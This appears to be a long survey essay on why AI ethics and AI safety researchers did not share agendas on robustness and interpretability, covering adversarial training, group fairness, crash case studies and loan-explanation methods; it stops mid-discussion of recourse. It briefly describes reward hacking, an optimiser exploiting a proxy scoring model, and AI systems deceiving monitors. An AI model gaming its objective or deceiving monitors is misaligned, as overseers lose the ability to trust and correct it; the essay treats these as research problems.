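# Why robustness, interpretability and value specification did not become joint research agendas for AI ethics and AI safety

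## The two communities and the problems they were urged to share

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that study the harm AI can do. The AI ethics community works on fairness, accountability and transparency, mostly in systems already in use, such as software that scores loan applicants or advises judges on who should stay in jail before trial. The AI safety community works on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, and many of its members are motivated by worry about systems far more capable than present ones. From about 2018, several researchers argued that the two communities had problems in common and should cooperate. The technical problems that recur in that discussion are robustness, interpretability and value specification. Both communities went on to study all three, but mostly separately.

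### How a trained model gives rise to the three problems

A model is a mathematical function f_θ with many adjustable values θ, called parameters. To train it, developers collect examples, each pairing an input x with the wanted answer y. They choose a formula ℓ, called the loss, that scores how bad each output is, then run a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over the examples is low. A bank might train a model this way on old loan applications, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid. Developers train chatbots with the same kind of procedure, using text.

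Each part of that expression can cause problems. A low average loss can hide bad results on particular inputs, such as those an attacker has altered, those unlike the training examples, or those from a small population group. Robustness means performing acceptably on a stated set of such inputs. Even when f_θ is accurate, people may be unable to tell from its parameters why it produced a given output, and interpretability research tries to explain why. Finally, the loss and the labels are only proxies for what people want. The bank wants sound and lawful lending, but it has only repayment records to train on. Value specification means stating what a system should aim for or respect in a form that developers can use for training.

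### Who the researchers are and what they fear

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces the history of several AI subfields and matches each with the danger that motivates it. For fairness in machine learning, the danger is inequality. Interest in biased software began among data-mining researchers and grew after ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported racial disparities in the tools courts use in pretrial detention. At about the same time, legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. Much of the technical work that followed defines fairness criteria. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, while group fairness compares acceptance or error rates between groups. Some of these criteria cannot be satisfied together, so choosing among them is a moral decision as much as a technical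 one. Fairness researchers are also open to concluding that a given system should not be built. The usual example is police facial recognition.

The two main venues for AI ethics are the yearly conferences FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates both to 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its researchers hold workshops at the large machine learning conferences and publish much of their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

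Andrus and colleagues name extinction as the danger that concerns AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superhuman AI could escape human control and end humanity. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned such worries into five engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: negative side effects; reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want; scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot check piece by piece; safe exploration; and robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training.

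The two groups also tend to diagnose the same failure differently. Roytburg and Miller observe that a safety researcher often looks for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher sees institutions and data that carry old inequities into new software. If a pretrial tool overestimates the risk posed by Black defendants, the safety researcher tends to ask first what the model was optimising. The ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose arrest records as the data, and whether a court should use a score there at all.

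These labels are rough. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people policed. They add that concern for distant generations is itself an ethical position. "Long-term" is also a poor label, since some of the harms it covers could occur within a decade. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that "alignment", the effort to make AI systems conform to human values, is sometimes counted as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. In their history, Andrus and colleagues include another subfield, research on robots and automated vehicles, where the main concern is physical accidents.

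Individual researchers also publish in both fields. Among authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's data, 51 percent had work that matched search terms from both. The method classifies people by the words in their papers, so the figure is better evidence of shared vocabulary than of shared allegiance.

Bristow and colleagues still find a real disagreement behind the stereotypes. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers generally put the chance of that in the foreseeable future near zero. This disagreement leads to disputes over urgency, money and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Bristow and colleagues also identify a difference in values that would remain even if the two sides agreed on the odds. Safety researchers tend to prioritize protecting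 the greatest number of people, including future people, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize those who now carry the heaviest burdens.

### Proposals for common ground, 2018 to 2021

The proposals were partly a response to a dispute between the two communities. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that alarm about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Two of the proposals named technical problems that both communities could work on. The others urged clearer conversation, shared training or common policy.

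Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, considered whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, funding or talent, and found a real conflict only over media attention. She argued that donors interested in advanced AI were unlikely to fund work that did not bear on it, and that a person motivated mainly by social justice would more likely work on algorithmic bias than on superintelligence. She named interpretability and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets them wrong, as highly relevant in both the immediate and the longer term. She wanted more people to work on both problems in current systems while keeping in mind whether the methods would scale to more advanced ones.

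She gives that only two sentences in her post and doesn't explain in them what would count as solving either problem. Her evidence that the two groups aren't rivals also weakens the case for the alliance she hopes for. If they have different donors, staff and concerns, they can get along well without ever starting a project together.

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a broader programme. He wanted the two sides, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", to work together on spreading a norm of social concern among AI researchers, on policy, and on technical research relevant to both near-term and long-term systems. He called such research "timeless" and gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as his example. The problems listed in that paper include one part of robustness and come close to value specification,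 because reward hacking and side effects both arise when a stated objective leaves out something people wanted.

Baum's evidence that both sides could support this agenda was weak, consisting of an interview in which Amodei said that people from each faction had praised the paper. None of the five problems, as the paper frames them, is about unequal error rates between groups or what a bank owes an applicant it has refused. Seven years later, Roytburg and Miller present the paper as the source of AI safety's technical agenda, which is not the same as an agenda both communities share.

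Proposals over the next two years moved away from technical problems. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and called the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations formed around present issues could shape long-term outcomes, so people worried about the long term should pay attention to them. Those working on present issues could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. A project on robustness or interpretability would be only one of many ways to act on this case for mutual attention.

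In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) blamed part of the trouble on vocabulary. Calling an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves far more advanced systems, or that its effects are far in the future, uncertain or extreme. They separated these meanings into four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity), each a matter of degree. In their example of the harm this confusion had done, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument never depended on its arriving soon. Separating the dimensions also revealed the neglected question of whether injustices that today's systems cause could become permanent.

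They recommended that researchers communicate better by saying which sense of "long-term" they mean, stating the assumptions behind their priorities, and finding out why other people's priorities differ. They expected this to lead to new collaborations, but named no technical problem for the collaborators to work on.

Andrus and colleagues came closer to a shared diagnosis in their 2021 paper. They argued that AI safety, fair machine learning and human-robot research were all exposed to a set of "abstraction traps" identified in earlier work on fairness. In the portability trap, a designer applies a solution to a setting it does not fit, for instance by treating a loan decision like a pretrial detention decision. In the formalism trap, a mathematical definition misses part of what people mean by a word such as "fair". The formalism trap is very close to the problem of value specification.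 A safety researcher who infers a person's goals from behaviour and a fairness researcher who picks an error-rate criterion both express a social aim as a formula, which can leave out something important.

As a remedy, the paper proposed that graduate students in AI train in something like a medical or legal clinic, where they would have long contact with the people a system affects before deciding what the system should represent. Such students might later write a joint research agenda, but the paper does not contain one.

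In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law, to AI policy. People who disagree about reasons can still agree on an action, provided that their disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and the practical need is urgent. Stix and Maas suggested four areas where this could work: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation, and protection of citizens' political autonomy from systems that steer what they see and believe. On political autonomy, one side might fear commercial surveillance and the other might fear that some group will lock in its values permanently, but both could support the same transparency rule.

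Stix and Maas acknowledged that such an agreement may break when circumstances change, can cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy, and, if made carelessly, may settle on principles too vague to act on. It also transfers poorly from law to research. Two groups can vote for the same rule for different reasons, but in research, the reasons for caring about a failure tend to determine which failures get measured. The disagreement that a policy coalition can set aside therefore returns when someone has to design an experiment.

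### What would count as a joint agenda

A shared panel or a friendly citation can easily satisfy a call for cooperation, but a joint research agenda requires three things. First, the two communities need a problem statement they both accept, describing what goes wrong, for whom, and what would count as solving it. Second, they need a shared benchmark for comparing methods, so that each side recognizes the other's gains. Third, they need co-led projects, in which members of both communities choose the questions and direct the work.

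Recent writing on the divide supports at least the first two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "critical bridging" for cooperation that doesn't hide real disagreements, and they include in it defining problems and designing evaluations together. Roytburg and Miller describe the two fields' empirical standards as having almost no overlap. They suggest a benchmark that would require a model to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards) while also meeting a group fairness constraint.

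Two teams can use the same technique without meeting any of the tests. Suppose both have software that estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. One team runs it on the bank's loan model because refused applicants cannot contest the decision. The team succeeds when an applicant learns something true and usable, and it would test its work with applicants. The other team runs the software on a language model because it suspects that training has produced an aim the developers did not intend. The people at risk are those the model may later affect, and the team succeeds if it catches the aim before release. It would test its work on models whose hidden aims it already knows. Neither team needs the other's results or members, so both could cite the same software for years without knowing about each other.

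Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use this distinction in their scale for rating how far papers integrate the two fields. A paper that uses the other field's techniques purely as methodology scores 2 out of 4. To get the top score, a paper must offer a joint framing, problem definition, method or governance proposal that serves both fields.

Roytburg and Miller put more weight on borrowing methods. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, could give ethics researchers the deep audits they have long asked for, and that participatory design could help safety researchers find out which human values to aim at. Both exchanges would be useful and either could grow into joint work, but borrowing a method does not in itself change the borrower's question or standard of success.

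The three tests are hard to meet, and failing them is not necessarily a loss. Stix and Maas said that the communities need not merge and that variety is generally good for a science. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise distinguish bridging problems from bridging communities, and acknowledge that forcing the communities together could dilute independent lines of work. Joint work is rare by any of these tests. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 9.5 percent as mixing the two fields and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties stayed within one community.

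## Robustness against attack, changed conditions and unequal performance

Researchers in both communities formulate robustness in much the same mathematical way, so it looks like the easiest of the three problems to work on together. They list the hard cases a model may face, find the one where it performs worst, and train it to do better there. But safety researchers have mostly listed attacks and unfamiliar conditions, while ethics researchers have mostly listed groups of people, and a model can improve on one list while getting worse on the other.

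### Three notions and their formulas

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over examples, E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]. Each notion of robustness adds a maximum to that expression.

A model has worst-case robustness to small input changes if its answer stays right whenever someone alters the input slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave a widely used formulation of this. The researcher first chooses an "attack model", a set S of the changes an attacker may make to an input. For images, S often contains every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount, so that a person would hardly notice. Training then repeats two steps. A search procedure looks for the change in S that raises the loss most, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered input. If developers get this worst-case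 loss close to zero, no attack in S will work, but this doesn't show whether attacks outside S would.

Robustness to distribution shift concerns a change in the whole population of inputs. The bank might open branches in another country, or a recession might change who applies for loans. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe the general task as choosing a set 𝒬 of populations the model might encounter and training it to minimise the average loss on the worst of them. A very broad 𝒬 protects against many shifts, but can also produce an overly pessimistic model, trained for conditions that will never occur.

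Performance on the worst-off group is a special case of this. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into known groups and let 𝒬 contain every possible mixture of them. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't be higher than the loss on the worst group. Minimising the worst-case loss over 𝒬 therefore means minimising the highest group loss. They call this group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO.

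| Notion | Training objective | What the maximum ranges over | Who chooses that set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small input changes | min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} ℓ(f_θ(x+δ), y) ] | Changes to a single input | Someone describing what an attacker can do |
| Distribution shift | min_θ max_{Q∈𝒬} E_Q[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] | Whole populations of inputs | Someone guessing at future conditions |
| Worst-off group | min_θ max_{g∈G} E_g[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] | Groups within the population | Someone dividing people or examples into groups |

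Whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the average matters as much as the set it is taken over. Adversarial training takes it inside, finding the worst change for each input and then averaging the loss over all inputs, so a large group still counts for more than a small one. Group DRO takes it outside, averaging the loss within each group and then using only the highest group average, however small that group is.

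Disagreements about S are mostly about facts, such as what attackers can do, while disagreements about G are partly moral because the choice of groups determines whose losses count. For example, a bank might take its groups from anti-discrimination law, while applicants it refused might ask it to look separately at people with irregular incomes.

Distribution shift is the topic on which the two communities come closest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that both study it but measure different things. Safety researchers measure how far performance falls when conditions change, including for systems that keep learning or that interact with other agents. Ethics researchers measure whether a model that was fair before the change stays fair after it. The bank's model could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

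### When a defence raises the average and hurts a group

Suppose that 90 percent of a service's users belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Under attack, the model is right 60 percent of the time for group A and 35 percent for group B, so its average accuracy is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 35 = 57.5 percent. Developers then add a defence that raises accuracy under attack to 70 percent for group A but lowers it to 30 percent for group B. The average rises to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent.

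The defence raises average accuracy under attack by 8.5 points, so it succeeds by the adversarial-training objective, but it does worse by the group objective because accuracy for the worst-off group falls from 35 to 30 percent. A developer who reports only the average will not notice this loss.

It is possible to write an objective that combines both concerns:

min_θ max_{g∈G} E_g[ max_{δ∈S} ℓ(f_θ(x+δ), y) ]

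This minimises the loss under attack for the worst-off group, so it would reject the defence in the example. The justification is practical as well as moral, because an attacker who can choose whom to target will choose group B, where attacks now succeed 70 percent of the time instead of 65. The two fields could therefore share a mathematical statement of the problem, but somebody would still have to decide what goes into G and S, and how much average performance to give up.

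### What experiments found about unequal performance

The gap between average and group accuracy can be very large. Sagawa and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the errors of commercial face-analysis software across skin types and genders. A later study of adversarial training also cites it. Sagawa and colleagues studied the problem on tasks they chose themselves, where they knew in advance which shortcut a model was likely to learn.

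In one task, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training data appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 images showed one on land, so a network could do well by looking at the background. In another task, the network judged whether a celebrity's hair was blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so the network could use gender as a shortcut. In a third, the network had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and words such as "never" were a misleading clue to contradiction.

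After ordinary training, average accuracy on new examples was 97.3 percent for the birds, 94.8 percent for hair colour and 82.5 percent for the sentences, but accuracy on the worst group was 60.0, 41.1 and 65.7 percent. Switching to the group objective made little difference on the last two tasks. Large networks can fit every training example, including those in the smallest group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the procedure has nothing left to improve, even though the network still fails on new members of the smallest group.

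The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data so closely, for example with a penalty on large parameter values. When both methods used a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on hair colour was 86.7 percent with the group objective and 37.8 percent with ordinary training. The group objective had lower average accuracy, at 93.5 percent compared with 95.8. On the bird task, its worst-group accuracy was 84.6 percent, compared with 21.3 for ordinary training.

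The procedure treats blond men and waterbirds on land in the same way. A safety researcher can read the bird result as a warning about models that rely on the wrong features and fail when conditions change, and an ethics researcher can read the hair result as a warning about demographic stereotypes. Both can use the same algorithm without revising it to suit the other. But the method needs a group label for every training example, so it does not offer the same protection to groups that nobody thought to label. Sagawa and colleagues chose their groups from prior knowledge of the shortcuts.

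Some of the same researchers had already tried to do without group labels. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) address services such as speech recognition, whose providers often have no demographic records. Their method minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a limit r. If the smallest group makes up a share α of users, setting r = (1/α − 1)² makes this worst-case loss at least as high as any group's average loss. For a group of 10 percent, r is 81. In practice, the method ignores examples with a loss below some threshold and gives extra weight to those far above it. The developer chooses the smallest group size to protect, without having to name the groups.

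People who get bad results from a service tend to leave it, so the next version of the model trains on fewer of their examples and works even worse for them. They also simulated this process with two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, chance differences grew until, after 500 rounds, almost nobody from one group remained. Their method kept accuracy for the minority at about 80 percent.

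They then tested the approach on people, using a text autocomplete system. They trained ten simple language models on 366,361 tweets, half with ordinary training and half with their method, and varied the share of tweets in African-American English from 10 to 90 percent. They recruited 1,000 online workers to copy out ten tweets each, in either African-American or Standard American English, with the help of one of the models. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share willing to continue from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for the majority dialect.

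This is some evidence that the approach helps real users, but the workers were copying assigned tweets and may not have spoken the dialect themselves. Hashimoto and colleagues also used the survey answers to simulate the changes over time, because a live experiment would have cost too much. They advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, since the high-loss examples it finds may not match the groups known to suffer discrimination. The bank therefore still faces the question of who names the groups.

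They also warned that fairness to unknown groups may conflict with defence against attackers. Statisticians have traditionally made estimates robust by discarding outliers, in case someone has corrupted them, but a method that protects unknown minorities gives those points more weight. Bad examples that an attacker plants in the training data may look just like a small group that the model serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to such tampering.

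### How defences against attack can widen the gaps

In the invented example, a defence harmed one group. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class has the same number of photographs, so the differences between classes did not come from a shortage of examples in some of them.

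With ordinary training, the network misclassified 11.3 percent of unaltered cat photographs and 1.8 percent of car photographs. Adversarial training raised these error rates to 34.8 percent for cats and 6.1 percent for cars. The attack had fooled the ordinary network every time. After adversarial training, it succeeded on 82.7 percent of cats but only 34.3 percent of cars. Cats lost the most accuracy on unaltered photographs and gained the least protection, but no class became easier to attack than before, so this case is milder than the invented example.

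Xu and colleagues analyse a simple case mathematically. Two bell-shaped classes are centred at equal distances on either side of zero, and a straight boundary separates them. One class is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. An attacker who can move any input by ε can push members of each class toward the other. Training against this attack is equivalent to training with both centres ε closer to zero, which shifts the best boundary toward the harder class. The classifier then makes more errors on that class and fewer on the easier one, even when nobody is attacking. The proof covers only linear classifiers and two classes of this kind, but it shows that the defence itself can cause a disparity.

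Their proposed remedy minimises the overall error under attack while limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average, both under attack and on ordinary inputs. For the two groups of users above, a limit of 25 points under attack would permit the original model, because group B's error of 65 percent is 22.5 points above the average of 42.5. It would rule out the defended model, whose error of 70 percent for group B is 36 points above the average of 34. Other researchers proposed further remedies, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still judged the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory.

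Xu and colleagues mention face identification, where unequal protection could leave some ethnic communities less safe than others. Their experiments compared classes of images, not groups of people, so extending the results to communities is a conjecture. It rests on the assumption that some groups' faces are harder for a network to classify, just as cats are harder to classify than cars.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, did examine groups of people, and they presented the work at FAccT in 2021. They measure how far an input lies from the model's decision boundary, the line at which the model's answer changes. An input close to the boundary needs only a small push to cross it. For a group P and an attack of size τ, they define robustness bias as the absolute difference between two shares:

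RB(P, τ) = | Pr(distance > τ, for correctly classified members of P) − Pr(distance > τ, for everyone else classified correctly) |

They illustrate this with two classifiers that both label every point correctly. An attack on the first can reach 70 percent of the points in one group and 30 percent in the other, which leaves 30 and 70 percent out of reach, so the bias is 0.4. The second has zero bias because an attack can reach 30 percent of each group. An auditor who compared only error rates would find no difference between the two classifiers.

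The distance is too difficult to measure exactly for a large neural network, so Nanda and colleagues estimate it. A successful attack gives an upper limit, and methods for certifying that an answer will not change within some radius give a lower limit. They applied these estimates to two general image sets and two sets of face photographs, and in almost all cases found some subgroup that was less robust than others. In one illustration, a change of a given size altered the predicted age of a Black woman but not that of a white man. They add that predicting age from a face is a flawed task with many ethical problems, and that they used it only to show the disparity.

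This work applies a technique from research on attacks to a question about fairness, but it isn't a joint agenda with AI safety. Its hard cases are slightly altered photographs, and the people at risk are those whom a classifier serves badly today. A safety researcher worried about future autonomous agents could accept every result, but none measures the failure that concerns him.

Robustness looks especially isolated in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's survey of 3,555 papers. They classed 59 of these as bridging papers, which engage with the other field's positions and join both sets of concerns. None of the 59 addressed robustness and adversarial resilience, compared with 20.19 percent of the papers that do not engage with the other field. The count may miss papers that dealt with robustness only in passing, because one of the two authors assigned at most three topics per paper from the title and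 abstract, but the difference is still large.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list cases where one safeguard interferes with another, and propose that the two fields study such interactions systematically, including whom they harm. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic output from language models had been found to bias the models against marginalized groups. Ghazi and colleagues proved in the same year that it is harder to train a model to be both robust and private than to achieve either alone. Of the possible joint projects on robustness, the study of these interactions most clearly needs both fields, because people who test safeguards one at a time will not find the conflicts between them.

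### One list of problems, argued twice

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research directions for an academic audience. Hendrycks later helped write a post that revisited many of the same directions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people worried about extinction risks. The post described how each direction might help prevent an existential catastrophe. According to the post, the reason for revisiting them was that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

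That account's discussion of robustness to attack covers much more than altered photographs. Developers might train one AI system to score how well an outcome matches human values, and a second to get the highest score it can. The scoring system is only a proxy for those values, so it will give high scores to some outcomes that people would hate, and a capable second system will tend to find them. The second system is then the attacker, even though it is doing what its developers trained it to do. If developers can make the scoring system hard enough to fool, pursuing the real objective becomes the easier way to get a high score. The post adds that systems which watch for destructive behaviour must also withstand attempts to deceive them.

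The two framings lead to different research. Someone who wants a reliable road-sign detector can choose a plausible set S and stop when attacks within it rarely succeed. Hendrycks and his co-author wanted minimal assumptions about the adversary, and systems that could withstand large and unexpected attacks. One criticism they list is that most research examines particular small changes to images and neglects unforeseen attacks and large distortions. The adversarial-training objective also averages over inputs, so it allows a few to remain very vulnerable if the rest do well, but an optimiser searching for a high score may need only one vulnerable input.

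Arguing for the list twice allowed academics to work on these problems without first accepting a view about extinction. But as with the policy agreements that Stix and Maas recommended, the disagreement returns when someone has to choose the test cases. Academics may consider a problem solved long before the forum's readers would. The post gives adversarial robustness its top rating for importance but its lowest for neglect, because many people already worked on it. Larger systems and long-term threats, however, got little attention, according to the post.

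Neither argument was addressed to ethics researchers in particular. The forum post's reasons for working on adversarial robustness include safer proxies, better monitoring and extreme reliability, but not unequal protection between groups. That reason would have been easy to add, since a scoring system might well have more weak points when it scores people who are rare in its training data. This is a guess, though, and testing it would take an experiment like the one Nanda and colleagues ran on faces.

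### Failures outside the vocabulary

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to how lists of AI safety problems describe failure. They compared each of three problems from the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues with real failures. Robustness was not among the three, but their argument applies to it, and two of their cases involve a system that misread an unusual scene.

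They chose two car crashes to illustrate safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial without doing harm. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla in Florida crashed after failing to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could override the system but had come to rely on it and did not react in time. The Board named overreliance on automation as a key cause and found that the car did not monitor the driver's attention well enough.

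Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations, as their example of negative side effects. Netflix released customers' viewing records for the contest, and some customers sued over the exposure of their private information. On the 2016 list, a side effect is something a designer did not intend, but Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may know its product harms others and go ahead because the company benefits. They also include harm done before a system makes any decision, such as harm to badly paid workers who label disturbing material.

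Their example of scalable oversight is IBM's Watson, which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million over five years trying to turn into an adviser for cancer doctors. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and it adapted poorly to new evidence. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a new drug won approval on results from 55 cancer patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Watson would not have changed its recommendations based on four cases. When the project closed, no doctor had been confident enough to use the tool on patients.

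Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that accidents come from whole organisations and the people around a system, and hardly ever from a technical malfunction alone. They want researchers to derive safety problems from real failures, pay attention to mistakes in ordinary engineering, and let the people affected help set the requirements. Their evidence is limited because they picked a few cases to fit three definitions. These cases show that the vocabulary omits important causes, but not how often those causes matter most.

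The best reply is that nobody offered the lists as complete explanations of accidents. The forum post that Hendrycks helped write explicitly limits itself to AI safety problems that suit empirical machine learning research and where progress need not make AI more capable in general. Technical failures also contributed to both car accidents. If Uber's software had recognised the pedestrian in time, the neglected reviews and the distracted operator might not have mattered that day. And the cases that worry safety researchers most have no precedent, so the problems cannot be derived from past disasters.

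Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, takes the objection further in his response to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of risks and remedies by 96 experts. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in software-controlled systems, and on its pioneer Nancy Leveson. He argues that a model's reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. It is not sufficient because a very accurate face-recognition system can help a government persecute a minority more efficiently. It is not necessary because people can manage unreliable predictions safely. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but aviation copes because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

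The first half of this is compatible with the reply, since robustness researchers need not claim that robustness is enough. The second half is stronger, because it implies that money spent on improving a model might do more good if it went to training operators or limiting where the model can be used. But the aviation example depends on people who notice an error in time and can correct it. That condition failed in both car crashes, and it may be harder to meet when an AI system acts too fast for anyone to check or when an attacker looks for errors nobody will notice. Dobbe would answer that such a system should not be in use at all. For safety-critical work he recommends simpler models, or no general-purpose AI.

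A robustness researcher who studied the Tempe crash would test the detector on more pedestrians outside crosswalks. Raji and Dobbe would ask why managers so rarely reviewed their operators, and whether Tempe residents had any say in the tests on their streets.

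## Interpretability as an explanation owed to the person affected

Interpretability looks more promising than robustness as a shared problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that transparency is one of the core concerns on which the two communities' research overlaps significantly. But the communities usually want to make different things transparent, and to different people. Ethics researchers mostly ask what an institution owes someone when it makes an automated decision about them. If a bank refuses a loan, they think the applicant should get reasons she can understand and use to challenge the refusal or to get a different answer next time.

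Most of the technical work offers post-hoc explanations, which explain a model's output after the fact without examining its internal computation. Three common kinds would give the refused applicant quite different information.

### One refused loan, explained in three ways

Suppose the bank's model uses only three facts about each applicant:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in current job

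Income and debt are in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 6. An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €10,000 and has been in her job for one year scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, so the bank refuses her. Real models may have hundreds of inputs and no such simple formula, but here each explanation is easy to check by hand.

A feature attribution divides the gap between her score and some baseline score among the inputs. One popular method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The method switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to hers, records how much each switch moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order. In a model that only adds its inputs together, the order makes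 no difference, and the attribution for input j is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − b_j)

where w_j is the model's weight for that input, x_j is her value and b_j is the baseline value. Suppose the bank compares her with its average applicant, who earns €35,000, owes €5,000, has been in the same job for three years and scores 8.5. Her income then accounts for −1 point of the difference, her debt for −1.5 and her time in the job for −2. She learns that her short time in the job counted most against her.

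The bank could also have compared her with the average applicant of her own age, who earns €28,000, owes €4,000 and has been in the job for one year. In that comparison, her income counts slightly in her favour (+0.4), her time in the job has no effect, and her debt (−1.8) is the only factor against her. Both calculations are correct and use the same model, but neither list shows her how much would have to change for the bank to approve her application.

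A counterfactual explanation describes a change in her circumstances that would have led to a different outcome. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program searches for an altered input x′ that solves

arg min_{x′} max_λ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is her real application and y′ is the score she needs, 6. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from her real application. The program raises the weight λ until the altered application scores close enough to y′, which gives the nearest application that would have succeeded. Wachter and her co-authors divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, so that changes in euros and years can be compared.

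Suppose the typical variation is €8,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and two years for time in a job. She needs two more points, which she could get with €10,000 more income (a distance of 1.25), about €6,700 less debt (1.67) or two more years in her job (1). The last distance is the smallest, so the program reports that she would have got the loan with three years in her job instead of one. This explanation is true, short and easy to follow, and the bank doesn't have to publish its formula to give it, but it is little help to someone who needs the money this month.

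Recourse is a change she could actually make. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), define it as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model by altering inputs that are within her control. The search becomes

min_a cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) ≥ 6 and a ∈ A(x)

where A(x) is the set of actions open to her and the cost stands for how hard each one is. A(x) leaves out changing her age or her past. If paying off €6,700 of debt is the cheapest action left, that is her recourse. For some applicants no available action is enough, and an auditor can count how many people in each group are in that position.

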